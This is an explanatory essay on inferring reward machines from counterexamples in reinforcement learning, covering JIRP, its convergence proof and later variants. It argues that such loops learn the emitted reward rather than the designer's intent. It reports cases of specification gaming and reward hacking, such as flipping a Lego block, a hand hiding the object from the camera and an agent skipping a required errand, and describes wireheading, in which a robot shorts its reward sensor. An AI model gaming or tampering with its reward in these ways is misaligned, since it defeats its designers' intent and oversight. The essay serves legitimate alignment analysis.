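# Agreement with the Reward Signal and Fidelity to the Designer's Intent in Counterexample-Guided Reward Inference

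## What is the difference between the intended reward, the emitted reward and the agent's hypothesis?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most numerical reward. Some agents also keep an explicit hypothesis about what the reward depends on, and revise it whenever its predictions disagree with the rewards they receive.

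*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a common mismatch with a household robot that has to tidy a living room. The designer wants everything back where it belongs, but the reward function in the code only rewards having as little visible clutter as possible, which the robot can achieve by hiding things under tables. Suppose, going beyond that example, that the robot has to infer the reward function from experience. In its first week all the clutter happens to lie on the floor, so its hypothesis is that a clear floor earns the reward. The intended reward, however, is for toys in the toy box, and the emitted reward is for nothing in view of the camera. When the robot piles the toys on the sofa and receives no reward, it changes its hypothesis to "nothing in view". It now predicts the emitted reward correctly every time, but it has put the toys under the sofa instead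 of in the toy box.

The dispute is over whether this kind of loop brings an agent closer to what its designer wanted, or only closer to the rewards it receives. Sceptics argue that comparing predictions with rewards can expose errors only in the hypothesis, so if the rewards differ from what the designer wanted, the agent will accurately learn the wrong rewards.

The *intended reward* is the reward function that would express what the designer wants. The agent never observes it directly. The *emitted reward*, or reward signal, is the number that the environment or a grading program sends to the agent. The *hypothesis* is the agent's current explicit model of the reward function.

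### Rewards that depend on history

In the standard set-up, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, lay out, the agent is at each step in some *state* (its position in a building, say). It chooses an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing: for every state, a probability for each available action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*, which is the sum

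G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and at most 1; below 1, it makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps later counts as about 35, and one that arrives twenty steps later as about 12.

This mathematics does not refer to what anybody wants, and the reward arrives from the environment just as the state does. That makes it easy to forget that, as Toro Icarte and colleagues put it, "someone must program those reward functions", even when the agent acts in the real world. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point and gives two reasons why the programming is hard. The state may come as raw pixels, for example, which give the programmer no convenient building blocks. The behaviour that deserves the reward may also stretch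 over time, as when someone opens a freezer, takes something out and closes the door again.

The freezer is a problem because the usual reward function depends only on the latest step, which consists of the state, the action and the next state. Such a reward is *Markovian*. Closing the freezer door can be exactly the same step whether or not anyone took something out first, so a Markovian reward must be the same in both cases unless the state records what was taken out. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which an agent must go to a target and come back. The right reward for a step along the path depends on whether the agent is going out or coming back. Such rewards are *non-Markovian*, or history-dependent, and they need some form of memory.

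### Labels, traces and reward machines

A reward machine is a compact way to provide that memory. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear, small example. An agent moves around an office grid where letters mark some of the locations. It moves one cell at a time in four directions, with a small chance of slipping. The agent has to visit b, then d, then c, and receives 100 on completing the sequence. It receives −50 if it reaches c without first visiting b and d, and −10 for every visit to g.

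A *label* is a named high-level event that the agent can detect, such as "at b". A labelling function maps each step to the set of events that have just occurred, which is empty for most steps in the office. A *trace* is the sequence of labels in one episode together with the rewards received. If we leave out the steps without events, an agent that does the job correctly produces the labels b, d, c with the rewards 0, 0, 100. An agent that crosses g and then goes straight from b to c produces g, b, c with −10, 0, −50. Both episodes end with a step onto c, but the rewards for that step differ by 150.

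A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that reads labels and outputs rewards. The one for the office starts in a state q0 and moves on as the task progresses:

| Machine state | Progress so far | Reward at c | Reward at g | Event that advances the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | b still to come | −50 | −10 | b (to q1) |
| q1 | b visited | −50 | −10 | d (to q2) |
| q2 | b, then d visited | 100 | −10 | c (to q3, the end) |

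*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines the machine as a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, and two functions. When the machine is in state v and reads label ℓ, the transition function δ(v, ℓ) gives the next state and the output function σ(v, ℓ) gives the reward. If A is the machine, A(ℓ₁…ℓₖ) = r₁…rₖ means that A outputs those rewards when it reads those labels. The machine *encodes* a reward function if its outputs equal the actual rewards on every path the agent could take through the environment. Two machines can encode the same function and still give different outputs for label sequences that the environment never produces.

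The reward becomes Markovian again once the agent tracks both its cell in the grid and the machine's current state, so ordinary learning algorithms work. But the machine's memory is finite, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that no reward machine can express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has reached some state.

### Hypothesis error and signal error

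Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent the reward machine, whereas Xu and colleagues have the agent infer it. Their agent keeps a hypothesis reward machine, observes the rewards, and looks for a *counterexample*, which is a trace whose emitted rewards differ from those the hypothesis predicts. An inference algorithm then builds a new machine that is *consistent*, meaning it reproduces the rewards of every trace stored so far.

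Write I(h), E(h) and H(h) for the intended reward, the emitted reward and the hypothesis's prediction after some history h. A *hypothesis error* is a difference between H and E. A *signal error* is a difference between E and I. The distance between the hypothesis and the designer's intent is then the sum of the two:

H(h) − I(h) = [H(h) − E(h)] + [E(h) − I(h)]

The agent knows the values of both terms in the first bracket, at least for the histories it has experienced, but it doesn't know the value of I. The two brackets can also cancel, in which case the agent's hypothesis matches the intended reward but not the emitted reward.

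Other papers have distinguished E from I under different names. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) calls them the observed reward and the true reward, and connects them with a "corruption function" that maps the true reward in each state to the reward the agent observes. Where the signal is sound, the function leaves the reward unchanged. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) subtracts the true reward from a proxy reward and averages the absolute difference over the states and actions that a given policy visits. This measure seems sensible, since an error in the signal does no harm in states the agent never visits, but the same faulty reward function can do a lot of harm under a policy that visits those states often.

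The word "true" can mislead here because it is used in two senses. For Everitt and colleagues, the "true" reward is the one that corresponds to the designers' intent. For Neider and colleagues, the "true reward machine" is the one that defines the environment's rewards, which is the emitted reward. So a proof that an algorithm learns the true reward machine in the second sense is about the agent's hypothesis (H) and the emitted reward (E), not the intended reward (I).

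Mistaken labels are a separate fault. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning reward machines assume events are detected perfectly, and that detection errors lead to wrong machines. Suppose the office agent's detector misses b on a successful run. The trace then reads d, c with a final reward of 100, and the agent may conclude that b is unnecessary. The emitted reward was correct, so this is a hypothesis error, even though the agent reasoned correctly from the recorded trace. If the program that computes the reward relies on the same detector, the fault also causes a signal error.

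### Where signal errors come from

The emitted reward most often differs from the intended reward because the programmer left out a condition. Suppose that in the office grid b is a printer, d is a manager's desk and c is the post room, and that the designer wants a signed letter in the post. If the programmer checks for d before c but forgets about b, the agent earns 100 for going from the desk to the post room without a letter. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a real case, a Lego-stacking task in which the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. They did not require the top face to stay above the bottom face, or the red block to line up with the blue one, so turning the red block over was enough to earn the reward. Dharna and colleagues report a reward in the computer game StarCraft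 II for damage to enemy units, including their shields, that did not account for shields growing back.

Even a correct reward rule can produce the wrong reward if the measurement is faulty. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In their notation, the corruption function for the shower maps every true reward to 1. This is worse than ordinary noise because random errors with an average of zero average out over many visits, whereas the sensor reads 1 every time the robot is in the shower, so more visits don't reveal the error.

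An incomplete test is a third source. A program that grades the agent may check only some of what matters, or it may have a bug. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to a homework mark, which a student can earn by copying the right answers without learning anything. Human graders have the same weakness. In a robot-grasping experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people judged success from a single camera angle, so the robot's hand appeared to be holding the object when it was only between the object and the camera.

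The agent can also interfere with the reward channel itself, which is known as *wireheading* or reward tampering. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward that a human principal gives from the reward that the agent observes through the channel. If the agent has set its sensor to report 1, it observes 1 regardless of what the principal gave. Where the two rewards differ, "emitted reward" here means the one the agent observes. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that tampering needs a different remedy from other faults. Designers can replace a badly written reward with a better one, but to address tampering they need an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot come to control it.

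A reply in the LessWrong discussion of DeepMind's *Specification gaming* sorts these sources into two levels. Capturing the concept of the task is part of designing the specification, while making correct assumptions about the environment and protecting against tampering are part of implementing it. A designer who gets the concept right still has to deal with both implementation problems. Some cases are hard to classify. The StarCraft designers, for example, may have misdescribed the task or forgotten a fact about shields. The classification doesn't affect the definitions, because each of these faults makes E differ from I.

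### The cases

The office with the printer shows how the two errors combine. The designer always intends a reward of 100 for c after b and then d, and −50 for c otherwise. The program that emits the reward varies, and so does the agent's hypothesis about it.

| Case | The signal gives 100 at c after | The hypothesis predicts 100 at c after | Hypothesis error | Signal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
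| All three agree | b, then d | b, then d | no | no |
| Only the hypothesis is wrong | b, then d | b, with or without d | yes | no |
| Hypothesis and signal agree but miss the intent | d, with or without b | d, with or without b | no | yes |
| The hypothesis matches the intent but the signal does not | d, with or without b | b, then d | yes | yes |

In the bottom row, the two errors cancel, as in the equation above. On the route d, c, the hypothesis predicts −50 and the signal gives 100, so the prediction is off by −150. The designer would have given −50, so the signal is off by +150, and the two errors sum to zero. The tidying robot in its first week fits none of the rows because it had both errors and they did not cancel.

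*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking in many papers, is behaviour that earns a high emitted reward without doing what the designer intended. For example, an office agent might collect its reward of 100 by walking from the manager's desk to the post room with nothing to post.

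## How does a counterexample loop infer a reward function?

Several newer methods take their loop from JIRP (*joint inference of reward machines and policies*), an algorithm that Xu and colleagues published in 2019 and presented at the planning conference ICAPS in 2020. An agent running JIRP learns how to act and what the reward depends on at the same time. The episodes it runs to improve its policy also test its hypothesis about the reward.

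### One pass through the loop

JIRP starts with some initial hypothesis H, for example a machine with a single state that outputs 0 for every label, and with an empty set X of stored traces. The agent also keeps a table of numbers q(s, v, a). Each number estimates the discounted return that follows if the agent takes action a in environment state s while the machine is in state v. Every episode then goes as follows:

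1. The agent acts until the episode ends. It usually takes the action with the highest q-value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. It records the labels λ and the rewards ρ that it receives.
2. It feeds λ into the hypothesis and compares the predicted rewards H(λ) with ρ.
3. If the two agree at every step, it keeps the hypothesis, does not store the trace, and starts the next episode.
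4. If they differ anywhere, it adds the trace to X, infers the smallest machine that is consistent with X, resets the q-values and carries on with the new machine.

The learning in the first step is ordinary q-learning with one addition. After a step that brings reward r and leads to environment state s′ and machine state v′, the agent makes the update

q(s, v, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, v, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, v′, a′)]

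where the learning rate α sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The addition is that the agent makes the same kind of update for all the other machine states, using the rewards that the hypothesis predicts there. A step onto c before the agent has visited b therefore also teaches it something about reaching c afterwards. This speeds up learning when the hypothesis is right. When it is wrong, the extra updates use wrong rewards, which is a good reason to reset the table after a revision.

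The office task from the previous section, where c pays 100 after b and then d and −50 otherwise, shows how the revisions go. Leave out the cells marked g, and let every episode end at c. Suppose that the agent's first four counterexamples arrive in this order:

| Labels | Rewards received | Rewards predicted | A smallest consistent machine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | −50 | 0 | one state: c always gives −50 |
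| b, d, c | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, −50 | two states: c gives 100 once b has occurred |
| b, c | 0, −50 | 0, 100 | two states: c gives 100 once d has occurred |
| d, c | 0, −50 | 0, 100 | three states: c gives 100 after b and then d |

The second trace rules out every one-state machine, because a single state cannot output both −50 and 100 for c. Two kinds of two-state machine then fit the data, one in which b unlocks the reward and one in which d does, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The next two traces eliminate them in turn. Even the three-state machine may need revising, since the four traces also fit a version in which visiting d twice unlocks the reward. The agent would have to try visiting d twice to rule that version out.

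### Why the machine must be the smallest

For any set of traces X, a tree with one branch for each stored trace is a trivial consistent machine. It reproduces X perfectly but contains no information about other sequences. An agent relying on such trees would have to see nearly every label sequence before it could predict well. With the office's four events and the empty label, there are up to 5²⁰ label sequences of 20 steps, or about 95 trillion.

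A machine with few states has to reuse them, so what the loop learns from one trace carries over to others. The convergence proof by Xu and colleagues depends on choosing a smallest consistent machine, a requirement they compare to Occam's razor. A smallest consistent machine can still be wrong, as all of them were after the second trace in the table.

Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. To find the smallest consistent machine, JIRP uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, JIRP builds a formula that has a solution exactly when a consistent machine with k states exists. It stops at the first k for which the solver finds a solution and constructs the machine from that solution.

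*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) gives an encoding modelled on JIRP's. The variable d(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from state p to state q, and z(u, q) is true if the machine is in state q after reading u, the beginning of some stored trace. The constraints require exactly one next state for each state and label, and they require every run to start in state 0. They also require z(uℓ, q) to be true whenever z(u, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true. The paper's automaton only accepts or rejects, so encoding a reward machine requires further variables for its outputs and a constraint that the output at each step equals the stored reward.

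For the four office traces, the formula has no solution when k = 2. In the first trace, c gives −50 in state 0, so the reward of 100 must come from state 1. The third and fourth traces give −50 for c after b alone and after d alone, so both labels must leave the machine in state 0. Then b followed by d also leaves it in state 0, but the second trace requires c to give 100 there. The search therefore moves on to k = 3.

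SAT solvers have become very good at such problems, but Xu and colleagues found that the approach still does not scale to large ones. They therefore also offer a faster method, based on an algorithm called RPNI, which starts from the tree and merges states as long as the result stays consistent with X. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the sample, but the machine it produces can be larger than necessary.

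### The convergence theorem

Let |M| be the number of states in the environment and |A| the number of states in the reward machine A that encodes its reward function. A label sequence is *attainable* if the agent has a chance above zero of producing it. The theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to JIRP with exact minimal inference, under two conditions:

- The agent's exploration eventually reaches every attainable trace that fits into an episode.
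- Episodes last at least 2^(|M|+1) (|A|+1) − 1 steps.

Then, with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity, the hypothesis becomes equivalent to A on all attainable label sequences, and the policy converges to one that is optimal for the emitted rewards.

Random exploration is enough to meet the first condition. If n actions are available, each has a probability of at least ε/n at every step, so every attainable path has some chance of occurring in each episode and will eventually occur. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the minimum probability of a particular sequence of 20 actions is 0.025²⁰, or about 1 in 10³². Routes that the agent already favours are far more likely than this minimum, but routes that it avoids can stay close to it. A counterexample off the agent's usual path can therefore take a very long time to appear.

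Corazza and colleagues show that episodes can be much shorter than the second condition requires. If two reward machines disagree on some attainable sequence, they also disagree on one no longer than the product of the number of states in the environment, in the first machine and in the second. For a 9-by-12 grid with one state per cell and reward machines with three states each, this product is 108 × 3 × 3 = 972 steps. The formula in the second condition gives 2¹¹¹ − 1 steps, or about 2.6 × 10³³, which looks impossible to meet.

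### Why the revisions stop

The proof calls A the "true reward machine", again in the sense that its outputs are the emitted rewards.

Every trace in X came from the environment, so A is always consistent with X. Because JIRP always chooses a smallest consistent machine, no hypothesis has more states than A. Each hypothesis also gives the right rewards for all the counterexamples that refuted the earlier ones, so it cannot be equivalent to any of them. As long as outputs come from the finite set of rewards that the environment can emit, there are only finitely many machines with at most as many states as A. JIRP must therefore eventually stop revising.

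The loop's last hypothesis must agree with A on every attainable sequence. If it disagreed on one, it would also disagree on one short enough to fit into an episode. The agent would eventually produce that sequence, notice the mismatch and revise the hypothesis, which therefore could not have been the last. Once the hypothesized machine is right, tracking its state makes the reward Markovian, and the standard convergence result for q-learning applies.

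The two length bounds come from different ways of finding the short sequence. Xu and colleagues convert the environment into a deterministic automaton that reads labels. This automaton can have up to 2^|M| states, which makes their bound exponential. Corazza and colleagues, who credit an earlier paper led by Neider with a bound of the same form, instead take the shortest sequence on which the machines disagree. At each step they note the environment's state and the states of both machines. If the same combination of three states occurred twice, one could cut out the steps in between and the machines would still disagree at the end, so the sequence would not have been the shortest. The number of possible combinations therefore limits the length.

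The original proof has a small gap. Xu and colleagues show that the agent explores every attainable sequence at least once, but a sequence that contradicts the hypothesis has to appear after the hypothesis was last revised. An earlier appearance may not help, because the agent does not store traces that its hypothesis predicted correctly at the time. Corazza and colleagues prove for their own algorithm that every attainable sequence occurs infinitely often, and the same reasoning fixes the proof for JIRP.

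The proof also assumes that the same labels always bring the same rewards, because an ordinary reward machine cannot represent noisy rewards (*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, 2025).

### The three experiments

In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, a car has to cross a residential area. After 100 time units, it receives a reward of 1 if it has reached its destination and obeyed the right-of-way rules throughout, and 0 otherwise. The car must not stop at intersections on a priority road, but on an ordinary road it must stop at each one for exactly one time unit. The reward machine has separate states for driving on a priority road, driving on an ordinary road, having stopped on an ordinary road, and having broken the rules.

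JIRP reached an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps, while two baselines stayed near zero for up to two million. One baseline was q-learning with a record of which labels had occurred so far. Its failure is not surprising, because the record shows that the car has stopped somewhere but not whether it still has to stop at this intersection. The other baseline was a hierarchical method in which a top-level controller chooses the next label to aim for and neural networks choose the moves.

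The second experiment used a 9-by-12 office with four tasks, such as fetching coffee and taking it to the office. JIRP converged within 150,000 steps, while the baselines reached only 60% of the optimal average reward by 200,000. The third used a 21-by-21 grid modelled on Minecraft, where the agent had to make a plank, a stick, a bow and a bridge. JIRP needed up to 400,000 steps, and the baselines reached 50% of the optimal average reward within 600,000 (the paper's introduction gives 60%). Xu and colleagues claim on their conference poster that sampling efficiency can improve at least 20 times. That fits the driving task, where the ratio of two million to 100,000 is 20.

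The experiments don't test the theorem, because they used the RPNI method, for which Xu and colleagues say the guarantee fails, and episodes of between 100 and 1,000 steps. They show that the loop can work well in small worlds without its guarantee. In the driving task, the final machine in one typical run differed from the true machine but matched it on all attainable label sequences, which is all the theorem guarantees. The score in every task was the emitted reward, so the comparison with the baselines measures how quickly an agent learns to earn that reward.

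### An active variant: queries without a teacher

A JIRP agent only gets the counterexamples it happens to run into. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the agent looks for the traces it needs. The paper's algorithm, AFRAI-RL, adapts L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 method for learning a finite automaton with the help of a teacher. The learner can ask the teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, it asks whether a particular sequence belongs to the set the automaton accepts. In an *equivalence query*, it presents a complete hypothesis and asks whether the hypothesis is correct. If it isn't, the teacher has to provide a counterexample.

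In AFRAI-RL, the sequences consist of label–reward pairs, and a sequence belongs to the set if the environment emits those rewards for those labels. In the office, (b, 0), (d, 0), (c, 100) belongs and (d, 0), (c, 100) does not. The learner records the answers in a table whose rows are beginnings of sequences and whose columns are endings. An entry is 1 if the beginning followed by the ending belongs to the set, and 0 otherwise. For the ending (d, 0), (c, 100), the entry is 1 in the row for (b, 0) and 0 in the row for the empty beginning, so the machine needs different states for "b visited" and "nothing visited yet".

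Beginnings with identical rows share a state. The learner keeps making queries until extending any beginning by one step leads to a row already in the table, and beginnings that share a state still share one when the same step is added to each. The table then defines a machine.

In reinforcement learning nobody is there to answer the agent's queries, so it gets its answers from the environment. To answer a membership query, it has to produce the sequence of labels in the query. AFRAI-RL encourages this by building a small query machine that gives an internal reward of 1 each time the agent reaches the next label. The agent learns a separate q-table from these internal rewards while observing the rewards the environment emits. If it completes the sequence with the rewards in the query, the answer is 1. If the environment emits a different reward along the way, the answer is 0. If the sequence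 has not appeared after a set number of episodes (500 in the experiments), the agent provisionally enters 0 and changes it to 1 if the sequence appears later.

To answer an equivalence query, the agent does ordinary reinforcement learning with the hypothesis until a prediction fails, so the answer can never be "yes". If the hypothesis is correct, the agent finds no more counterexamples, but it may also find none for a long time if the hypothesis is wrong and counterexamples are rare.

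The guarantee is the same as JIRP's and requires the same minimum episode length. In the limit, the agent learns a machine that is equivalent, on all attainable label sequences, to the one that encodes the environment's rewards. The internal rewards only affect where the agent explores, and the environment's rewards still determine the answers.

Xu and colleagues compared AFRAI-RL with the SAT version of JIRP over ten runs per task:

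| Task | Training steps allowed | AFRAI-RL converged after about | JIRP converged after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | did not converge |
| Office: b, c, a, twice | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | did not converge |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Minecraft: hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | did not converge |
| Minecraft: spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | did not converge |

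Two other baselines, another method that learns reward machines and a standard deep-learning method called PPO2, converged on none of the tasks. According to the paper's introduction, AFRAI-RL converges at least "88.8% faster" than any baseline. This appears to be a mistake, since 4.0 million is 88.9% of 4.5 million and the saving on that task is about 11%. JIRP's failures on four tasks are also weaker evidence against it than they seem, because on the one task where it converged, it needed more steps than the other four allowed. AFRAI-RL's advantage on the first office task is still hard to dismiss, because it needed only a fifth of the steps allowed.

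### Changes to the mechanism in 2026

Later methods mostly change the loop's inputs. Neider and colleagues, for instance, use advice from the user to narrow the search for a machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labels, which someone would otherwise have to program for each environment. Each transition in its machines has a condition on the raw state, such as 2 ≤ x < 3, and its algorithm, LSRM, infers these conditions together with the machine.

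The search for the fewest states works as before, but the bounds are real numbers. LSRM therefore uses an SMT solver, which can handle arithmetic as well as true/false variables. In the more general of two settings, the user supplies only a template, such as a box with unknown edges, and the number of conditions per state. Where none of the inferred conditions applies, LSRM adds a transition that stays in the same state and predicts a reward of 0.

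LSRM's convergence theorem again concerns the machine "used in the environment". It assumes that the agent observes every state sequence infinitely often and that the templates can express the conditions in that machine. In a 15-by-11 office, a robot earned rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching one room, then another, and then returning to its starting point. LSRM learned an optimal policy, but when the user supplied the conditions, the machine it learned had one state fewer than the real one. Every episode ended with the reward of 10, so the machine's behavior after that point made no difference.

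With continuous coordinates, the policies were good but not optimal. Krug and Neider expected this because that version replaces the q-table with neural networks. The machine inferred from templates also had the edges of a room slightly wrong, so it gave the wrong reward in tiny regions at the boundary, such as where x is between 4.99995 and 5. The robot could discover the error only by landing in one of these regions.

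Corazza and colleagues use the loop to infer the cause of a hidden change in the environment, rather than a reward function. Their agent treats a patient by moving around a grid of gene sites. The patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited sites G1, G2, G1 and G4 in that order, and from then on they tend to get better. The agent cannot observe this switch, and rewards do not track it directly, so the counterexamples come from *markers*, which are events that can happen only before the switch (a rise in symptoms) or only after it (a spontaneous recovery). The agent recovered the correct cause, both here and in a traffic-signal task, and did as well as an agent that was given the cause from the start. Standard Q-learning failed to trigger the switch in 58% of its evaluation episodes.

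Unlike JIRP, this version by Corazza and colleagues needs the assumption that markers are *sound*, meaning that a marker never appears on the wrong side of the switch, because the agent uses the markers as evidence about something else. The corresponding step in JIRP's proof is that A is consistent with every stored trace, which is true by definition because A is the machine that outputs the emitted rewards. If A were the machine for the intended reward, the proof would also need a soundness assumption, namely that the emitted reward equals the intended reward on every trace the agent stores.

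## What does the loop learn when the emitted reward is wrong?

JIRP's convergence proof works for any emitted reward function that a reward machine can encode, including one that a programmer got wrong. The sceptics' argument builds on this:

1. The agent revises its hypothesis only when the emitted rewards of a trace differ from the rewards that the hypothesis predicts.
2. It builds each new hypothesis only from stored traces, which contain labels and emitted rewards.
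3. The convergence theorem applies whether or not the emitted reward matches the intended reward.
4. So if the theorem's conditions hold, the hypothesis ends up matching the emitted reward on every attainable label sequence, and the policy becomes optimal for the emitted reward.
5. If the emitted reward differs from the intended reward on some attainable sequence, the final hypothesis differs from the intended reward there by the same amount.

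Steps 1 and 2 restate how the loop works, and no variable in Xu and colleagues' pseudocode stands for the intended reward. Steps 3 and 4 rest on the convergence theorem, in which A is defined as the machine that produces the emitted rewards. Step 5 follows because, when H = E, only the signal error, E − I, remains.

The word "attainable" in step 5 excludes some apparent errors. In a taxi task that Neider and colleagues tested, the agent has to pick up a passenger at location A and take them to location B. Without advice, the algorithm inferred a machine that gives a reward of 1 when the passenger is at B and has no state for the pickup. This shorter machine gives the right reward for every sequence that can occur, because the passenger always starts at A and can only get to B by taxi.

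### An office where the program forgets d

This example uses the same office, with the printer (b), the manager's desk (d) and the post room (c), but simpler rewards. The intended reward is 1 for reaching c after b and then d, and 0 otherwise. The programmer forgets to check for d, so the program gives a reward of 1 for the first c after b and then ends the episode, even if the letter is unsigned.

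Suppose the agent starts with the best hypothesis the designer could hope for, the three-state machine for the intended reward. Leave out the steps without events. Where the data say nothing about a transition, assume that the machine stays in the same state and pays 0, which is also how Xu and colleagues fill in the transitions missing from their diagram of the driving task. Two counterexamples are then enough:

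| Labels | Emitted rewards | Predicted rewards | Smallest consistent machine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | one state: every c pays 1 |
| c, c, b, c | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | two states: c pays 1 once b has occurred |

After the first trace, the sample contains one b with reward 0 and one c with reward 1. A single state can reproduce this, so the smallest machine that fits the sample gives reward 1 for every c. The agent then goes straight to c, gets no reward, tries c again, and gets its reward only after visiting b.

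One state is no longer enough, since c has now produced rewards of both 0 and 1. The reward for c must be 0 in the starting state, so the first trace requires b to lead to a second state where the reward for c is 1. The repeated c in the second trace is also needed. If the trace had been c, b, c, the data would also have fitted a machine in which the first c leads to the second state. Because the second c also produced a reward of 0, the first c must have left the machine in its starting state.

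The new machine predicts the emitted reward correctly on every sequence that can occur, so no counterexamples remain. Without the assumption about unseen transitions, the agent might need a few more traces, such as b, d, c, to learn that d does not cancel the effect of b, but it would end up with the same predictions.

To work out the policy, suppose the agent never slips, the quickest route through b reaches c at step 7, and the quickest route that also visits d between b and c reaches c at step 13. Xu and colleagues' definition of the return leaves the first step undiscounted, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward at step 7 is multiplied by 0.9⁶.

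| Route | Return from the emitted reward | Return from the intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| b, c (7 steps) | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 | 0 |
| b, d, c (13 steps) | 0.9¹² ≈ 0.282 | 0.9¹² ≈ 0.282 |

The optimal policy skips d. It earns 88% more emitted reward than the route the designer wanted, but no intended reward. Skipping d is optimal for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, because γ⁶ is larger than γ¹².

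The same thing can happen to an agent without a reward machine. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching tool in which students can edit the rewards of a small world with pits. Setting the pit reward to 20 makes walking into the nearest pit optimal, and q-learning found that policy with all ten random seeds. Value iteration, which calculates the best policy directly from the known rewards, gave the same answer, so the agent had not failed to learn. The agent's behaviour looked identical in another setting where the written reward did not make the pit optimal, and the paper reports that this case was earlier misread as reward hacking.

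### What the revision did to a correct hypothesis

In the office, the agent's hypothesis matched the designer's intent before the first counterexample but not afterwards. On the route b, c, the starting machine predicted a reward of 0 for the last step, as the designer intended, but the program emitted 1. The hypothesis error (predicted minus emitted reward) was −1 and the signal error (emitted minus intended reward) was +1, so they cancelled. After the revisions, the hypothesis error is 0 but the signal error is still +1, so the machine predicts 1 instead of the intended 0.

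An agent that follows the designer's intended route, visiting b, d and then c, receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, as the intended machine predicts, so this route never produces a counterexample. The agent gets one only if it reaches c between b and d. The theorem's exploration condition, which makes the loop learn the emitted reward reliably, also guarantees that the agent will eventually do this and that the loop will then discard the correct machine.

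JIRP also keeps nothing of the machine it replaces, because it infers the new one from X alone. A machine that always outputs 0 makes the same wrong prediction about b, c as the intended machine. So from the first counterexample on, an agent that started with a perfect description of what the designer wanted has the same hypothesis as one that started with no information. Parac and colleagues do carry over some information from the existing machine, by adding traces generated from it to the observed traces. In this office, that might keep the visit to d in the hypothesis for longer, but it would do the same for a visit the designer never wanted.

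Designers who state their wishes explicitly can run into the same problem. In the method of Neider and colleagues, a user can give advice in the form of an automaton that accepts the label sequences that may earn a positive reward. Our designer might supply one that accepts only sequences containing b, then d, then c. When the sequence b, c receives a reward of 1, the algorithm discards the advice because the agent experienced the trace, "showing that the advice was incorrect". The advice was wrong about the emitted reward, but it correctly described what the designer wanted.

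### Two designers, the same data

Suppose a second designer runs an office where letters need no signature. She wants b and then c, and her program gives a reward of 1 for the first c after b. This is the same program as before, but here it is correct. She also starts her agent with the three-state machine, perhaps because she copied it from the first office.

If the two offices have the same layout and the two agents use the same random numbers, the agents will produce the same traces, store the same two counterexamples, infer the same machines and learn the same policy. In both cases the loop has removed an errand, which was necessary for the first designer but not for the second.

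| | First designer | Second designer |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | b, then d, then c | b, then c |
| Program pays 1 for | the first c after b | the first c after b |
| Starting hypothesis | right about the intent | wrong about the intent |
| Final hypothesis | wrong about the intent | right about the intent |

The designers themselves supply different facts in only one row, the one for what they want, and the agent has no access to it. Everything the agent can access (labels, rewards, stored traces, q-values) is the same in both offices. JIRP can't get more out of such data, and whether a cleverer learner could is a more general question.

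### The four cases

The office table in the first section listed four combinations of hypothesis and signal, using the original rewards of 100 and −50 and a faulty signal that left out b instead of d. The table below shows the result of applying the loop to each combination. "Gap" is the absolute difference between the hypothesis and the intended reward on the route named in the row.

| Starting case | Counterexample | Case the loop ends in | Gap before | Gap after |
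|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | none | all three agree | 0 | 0 |
| Only the hypothesis is wrong | b, c pays −50, not 100 | all three agree | 150 | 0 |
| Hypothesis and signal agree but miss the intent | none (the gap is on d, c) | no change | 150 | 150 |
| The hypothesis matches the intent but the signal does not | d, c pays 100, not −50 | hypothesis and signal agree but miss the intent | 0 | 150 |

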